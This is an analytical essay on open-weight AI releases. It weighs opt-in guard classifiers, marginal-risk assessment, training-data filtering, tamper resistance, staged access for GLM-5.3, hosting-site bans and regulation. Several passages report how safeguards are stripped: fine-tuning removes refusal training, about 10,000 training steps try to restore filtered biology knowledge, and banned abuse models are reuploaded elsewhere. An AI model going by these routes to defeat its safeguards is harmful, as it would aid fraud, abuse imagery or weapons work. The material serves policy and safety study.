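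Suppose 10,000 fraudsters would each cheat ten people a year, for a total of 100,000 victims. Of these fraudsters, 4,000 use other people's apps and 6,000 run their own copies of a model. If every app adopted a safeguard that prevented half of the fraud committed through it, after allowing for fraudsters who switch to another model, 80,000 victims would remain. If friction also deterred 1,000 of those running their own copies, the number would fall to 70,000. It is clearly worthwhile for apps to adopt the safeguard here, but their doing so cannot protect the 60,000 people who would be cheated by fraudsters running their own copies.

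How well app filters prevent abuse imagery depends on the offender. Committed offenders choose models they can run privately, so filters in other people's apps do little to stop them. Many offenders are less committed. After thousands of sexual deepfakes spread through South Korean schools and universities in 2024, more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Default filters are more likely to stop offenders like these.

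The most skilled offenders also have a disproportionate effect because they make tools for everyone else. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the Foundation's analysts found 202 specialised models, some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls the general pattern "better shot", a milder version of best shot in which every contribution counts but the largest count for more. Catching one of these model-makers early could prevent far more abuse than catching one ordinary user. But once other offenders have copied the files, arresting the maker does not stop them from using the model offline.

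## What a decision to release weights can rest on instead

Publishing a guard classifier with a model helps the homework company, but it does nothing to stop an offender who runs a specialised abuse model offline. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to consider both cases. The classifier doesn't address the risks of weapons or abuse imagery, because the people behind those risks will not run it.

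This mistake is easy to make when a company lists all its safeguards together. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI had added safeguards to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. All three can work on Z.AI's own service. But screening and monitoring normally run outside the weights, so someone who downloads the model gets only the training, which fine-tuning can remove.

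OpenAI and Thinking Machines avoided this mistake when they explained their release decisions. Each tested what its model could do with the refusals trained away, and argued that the model added little to the risk people already faced. Thinking Machines also argued that open weights bring benefits a closed service can't.

### Where opt-in safeguards enter the decision

Let B be the benefit of publishing the weights, A the harm people would suffer through other people's apps if no app had safeguards, and M the extra harm done by people who run the weights themselves. As before, r is the share of apps that run the safeguard and c is the share of harm it catches. Publishing does more good than harm if:

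B > A × (1 − r × c) + M

The safeguard reduces only the harm done through apps. Suppose B is 100, A is 60 and M is 60, in arbitrary units. Without safeguards the harm is 120, so the developer should keep the weights private. If half the apps run a classifier that prevents 80% of the harm, the total falls to 96 and publishing becomes worthwhile. But if M were 150, publishing would not be worthwhile even if every app ran a perfect classifier.

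Opt-in safeguards can therefore change the decision for a model whose main dangers are accidents, such as a small tutoring model. The developer should base r on how many deployers actually run the safeguard, which may be far fewer than the developer hopes.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that there is no settled division of responsibility for safety between developers and deployers of open models. It recommends that developers say which protections they provide and which they leave to deployers. A homework company that read such a statement would know it had to supply its own output check.

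### What open weights are good for

Some benefits of releasing weights come from running a model on one's own machines. A hospital, for example, can use an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to another company. Other benefits come from changing the model, for instance by training it on a language that large companies neglect. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights let more people decide what a model may say, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for everyone.

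Open weights also benefit researchers. Companies regularly retire closed models, and researchers can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Much of the evidence that refusal training is shallow comes from researchers who could examine open weights directly, as Thinking Machines notes. Without open models, we would know less about how easily people can remove their safeguards.

These benefits have limits. Weights alone don't show what data a model was trained on, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce a few companies' control over computer chips. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits may outweigh the risks for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. It is harder to decide whether to release models that might be dangerous.

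### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond the risk from existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. Applied to the fraudster who writes fake bank letters, they look like this:

1. **Identify the threat.** Say what the misuse is, who would do it and what resources they have. Here it is a lone fraudster with a home computer.
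2. **Describe the existing risk.** Fraudsters already write convincing letters by hand or with other software.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Email services filter out many fraudulent messages, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Find out whether the new model lets the fraudster cheat more people than existing tools do.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** Email services might retrain their filters on letters from the new model.
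6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The assessment might assume, for example, that fraudsters will not soon automate their phone calls as well.

The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. None of the six showed by itself that open models increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because people could train an open image generator to reproduce a particular person and share the trained model with others who lacked the skill to make one, and plausible defences seemed hard to put in place.

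The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for such flaws. The researchers also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. By autumn 2026, an open-weight model had completed a simulated attack on a whole company network. A developer can therefore no longer rely on that judgement, though the six steps are still useful.

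The answer also depends on which models the new one is compared with. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with both closed and open-weight models. Thinking Machines mainly compared Inkling with open-weight models, which anyone can already download and alter. It acknowledged that matching existing models was not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make dangerous abilities easier to use. A model with no new dangerous abilities could still add risk if it runs on a much cheaper machine.

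Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot settle a release decision by itself. It offers no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk, and it covers only risks people have already thought of. The inequality above cannot settle the decision either, because nobody has reliable numbers to put into it.

### Small increases that add up

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues make the same objection to marginal risk assessment in general, because each release may look acceptable even when the total increase in risk is not.

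If each new model raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 10% over the level before it, and developers accept any increase of that size, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times as high as at the start. No developer has broken the rule, but it fails to limit the total risk because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

A developer could instead compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar, a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release. But if other companies have already raised the risk to about 2.4 times its starting level, a tenth developer that holds back because of the fixed baseline prevents only the last small increase and gives up all the benefits of its own model.

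So marginal risk can be the right measure for one company's decision but a poor rule for the whole industry. A shared limit would work better, though none exists. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Removing dangerous material before training

The other way to justify a release is to reduce M directly. A simple test for any proposed safeguard is whether it needs the attacker's cooperation, as an opt-in filter does. Removing dangerous material from the training data doesn't require that cooperation, because the developer does it before the attacker downloads anything.

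In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted models that had never learned a set of biology facts chosen as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a program then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of the terms.

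The stricter filter removed every document the program flagged, 8.42% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to put harmless documents back, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on a version of the biology test in which they could not compare the possible answers.

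The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on about 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models still resisted substantially at the end.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not undo the filtering either. The researchers compared it with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. When they trained the models on harmless encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. A homework company that trained a filtered model on essays would therefore be unlikely to give it that knowledge by accident.

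The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good training material would be harder. The biology documents and accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

### Where filtering fails

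A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each one. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passages, so it complements filtering, but every combination of the two defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

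O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. This argument is good if the attacker needs a single fact, but weaker if the attacker needs help understanding a difficult paper and adapting its method to the equipment available, which a capable model might provide.

The experimental models were also much weaker than current ones. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a model with strong general reasoning could work out what the filter had removed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Size could be the reason, since gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but the filter may also have been worse. It is hard to tell because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

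Before treating filtering as a success, a developer therefore needs to fine-tune the filtered model on dangerous material and measure how much dangerous capability returns.

Filtering works better on scientific knowledge than on tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere in it. Hacking is difficult to filter out because the knowledge that helps someone break into a program also helps a programmer secure it. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Filtering is therefore least proven against hacking, the crime in which open-weight models have improved fastest.

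### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Image generators provide a real-world test, because Stability AI changed its training data between versions. The first Stable Diffusion models were trained on internet images with little filtering. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company removed adult content from the training data. It appears to have included such content again for SDXL, released in July 2023, although its technical report did not say so.

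Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing altered image models, for explicit material linked to each generation. The fourth column below is calculated from their figures.

| Generation | Explicit altered models | Explicit models per ordinary one | Ordinary altered models | Search results for explicit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 | At least 179,345 |
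| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 | At least 300,000 |

The number of explicit models fell by a factor of about 200 between the first and second generations. Ordinary models also fell, by a factor of about 80, so most of the drop in explicit models reflects how few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. Filtering may have caused part of that unpopularity, since some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not make explicit images. The ratio of explicit to ordinary models is a more cautious measure of filtering's effect, and it fell by more than half.

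The comparison also can't show that filtering reduced total abuse, because anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. Filtering would have achieved much more if Stability AI had done it before its first release.

Stability AI's apparent return to unfiltered data suggests that developers may lose users if they filter their training data. A developer that says it filtered its data may also have done too little. Alibaba reported screening all the training data for its Wan 2.1 video model for inappropriate content, but Kamachee and colleagues found that the Wan family was among the most popular for making explicit videos. Alibaba published almost no detail about its screening method and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

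### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. One method disturbs the model's internal signals to provoke dangerous answers, then trains the model not to give them. Another, called unlearning, tries to erase particular knowledge. Both methods change the weights themselves, so an attacker who runs the model can't opt out of them.

So far these methods have not worked well on language models. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge. They also warn that some tests make a defence look more durable than it is, for instance because the testers did not try hard enough to break it.

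Results for image generators are somewhat better. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. That would be an obstacle for a teenager who has never trained a model, but probably not for people who make and share specialised abuse models.

O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to correct than missing ones. But the false documents often made the filtered models better at the biology test, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing. A newer approach stores dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the release, but researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

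For now, a developer can reasonably count tamper resistance only as extra work for the attacker, and should say how much. That statement should be one other people can test, such as "resists 2,500 steps" rather than "tamper-resistant."

### Staged access and GLM-5.3

A developer can also delay publishing the weights and widen access gradually. It might start with a few trusted organisations, then open a monitored service to the public, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Until the developer publishes the weights, it controls them, so its checks do not depend on users choosing to apply them.

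Z.AI did a short version of this with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks, until 28 August 2026, because of the model's hacking ability. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI planned to let vetted security organisations test the model first, then widen access through its service, and release the weights last.

There was a real reason for the delay. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.AI's statement that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, it scored 54.4, up from the previous version's 24.4. On a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of two leading closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still trailed them by a wider margin at exploiting flaws.

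These scores also make releasing GLM-5.3 harder to defend on marginal risk than releasing gpt-oss or Inkling. Thinking Machines could say that models as dangerous as Inkling were already available to download, but Z.AI was about to publish the model that later achieved the best result the security company Irregular had recorded for open weights.

Two weeks is long enough to run many tests, and perhaps for a large software company to fix some urgent flaws, but it is much too short for a hospital with old software and no security team. The delay also does not seem to have made the model refuse more attacks, since the released version refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. The delay probably helped most by warning defenders, but Z.AI has not published enough to show how much they did with the warning.

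A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI wrote its framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a neutral judge of the decision. Still, the delay set a precedent that other developers can improve on.

The GLM-5.3 licence adds a smaller control. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service. The review could lead a few very large hosts to add protections that cover thousands of apps. The requirement does not apply to smaller hosts, and criminals would ignore it.

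Staged access is a safeguard only if the developer is prepared to stop before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end in publication, but it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should halt the process. If a company has already announced the release date, testers can find problems but have little power to prevent the release.

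### Controls at sites that share models

After a developer releases a model's weights, sites that distribute models can refuse to host versions made for abuse. Someone looking for such a version cannot opt out of this safeguard, though they may find the version elsewhere.

In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people, a move the news site 404 Media called a major blow to the trade in fake sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited these models, but some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

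A year later, the researchers searched the two sites for words often associated with abusive image models, such as "undress" and "teen", and found more than 29,000 results. Many may be harmless, since a word in a model's name is weak evidence of its purpose, but moderators still seem to have a great deal to check.

Removing these specialised models is easier to justify than suppressing general ones. Kapoor and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop the spread of image generators that already run on a phone, but that acting against versions made to produce sexual images of real people is both feasible and warranted. A site that removes such a version takes little away from artists who use the original.

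Kamachee and colleagues argue that controls are still useful once one dangerous model is freely available, because obstacles can reduce harm without preventing all of it. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They are probably right about fake sexual images, where many offenders are impulsive and each one who gives up spares a victim. The opposing view is stronger for a weapon that could kill thousands, since a determined group needs to find only one copy of the model.

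### Defences that potential victims control

Some of the best defences against misuse protect the target, so they work wherever the attacker runs the model. For example, a bank can check an unusual payment by phone even if an unfiltered model on the attacker's laptop wrote the letter that prompted it.

A guard classifier can also serve as this kind of defence when a social media or email company runs it on its own traffic. The software may be identical to the filter that the fraudster chose not to run, but here the company, which wants to stop the fraud, decides whether to run it. A developer that publishes a good classifier can therefore reduce deliberate misuse a little, if platforms adopt it and it recognises the material.

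For fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues describe Stop NCII, a charity that coordinates the removal of known pictures across several platforms. This can limit how far a picture spreads, but it works less well on encrypted or anonymous services and cannot undo the harm if the offender has already sent the picture to the victim's classmates.

Screening by synthetic DNA companies is another such defence, because someone with an altered model and perfect instructions may still need a company to supply the material. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, so the most effective defences may be at later stages like this one. An attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen, so this defence depends heavily on how many suppliers do.

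Software companies can defend themselves by fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. Capable models help with this directly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an agent that searches for unknown flaws, helped to foil an attempt to exploit one. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and defenders have to keep up with every important flaw because an attacker needs only one that somebody has missed.

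A developer deciding whether to release a model can take these defences into account, but only those that already exist, because it cannot make DNA companies screen orders or hospitals update their computers. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-assisted harm, and little funding for them. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting society's systems total at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. No single company has much reason to pay for better defences, because the benefits are spread across everyone.

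### What the rules ask of developers

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI gives developers a procedure for deciding. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered to remove refusals. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms. The developer restricts access or widens it in stages.
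- **Red:** The model crosses a limit for an unacceptable outcome, such as serious help with a biological attack. The developer suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again.

Under the framework, an opt-in filter cannot move a model into the green zone if altered versions of the model are too dangerous, because whoever alters the model can also leave out the filter. This gives such filters about the weight they deserve, though the framework still recommends them for preventing accidents.

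Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody can supervise them all. The developer should judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and weigh this against how well society could withstand the harm.

The framework relies on a "holistic judgment" of these considerations rather than a formula, which leaves a company eager to release its model plenty of room to place it in the green zone. Even two developers who followed the procedure honestly could place the same model in different zones. An outside assessor with the power to disagree would make the zones more meaningful.

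The European Union's rules have more legal force. Its AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, helps them comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the Code encourages them to concentrate on adding safeguards beforehand, documenting the models clearly, and telling deployers about the risks.

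Tse and colleagues list further duties for openly licensed models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk: evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft or interference. Testing an open-weight model against attacks is of little use unless the testers also fine-tune it, because fine-tuning is one of the first things a capable attacker would try.

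The European rules also apply to some people who alter a model after its release. Someone whose changes significantly affect the model's abilities or its systemic risk becomes the "provider" of a new model and takes on a provider's duties. This gives a company that sells an altered model a reason to test it again, but it is unlikely to deter someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result under a false name.
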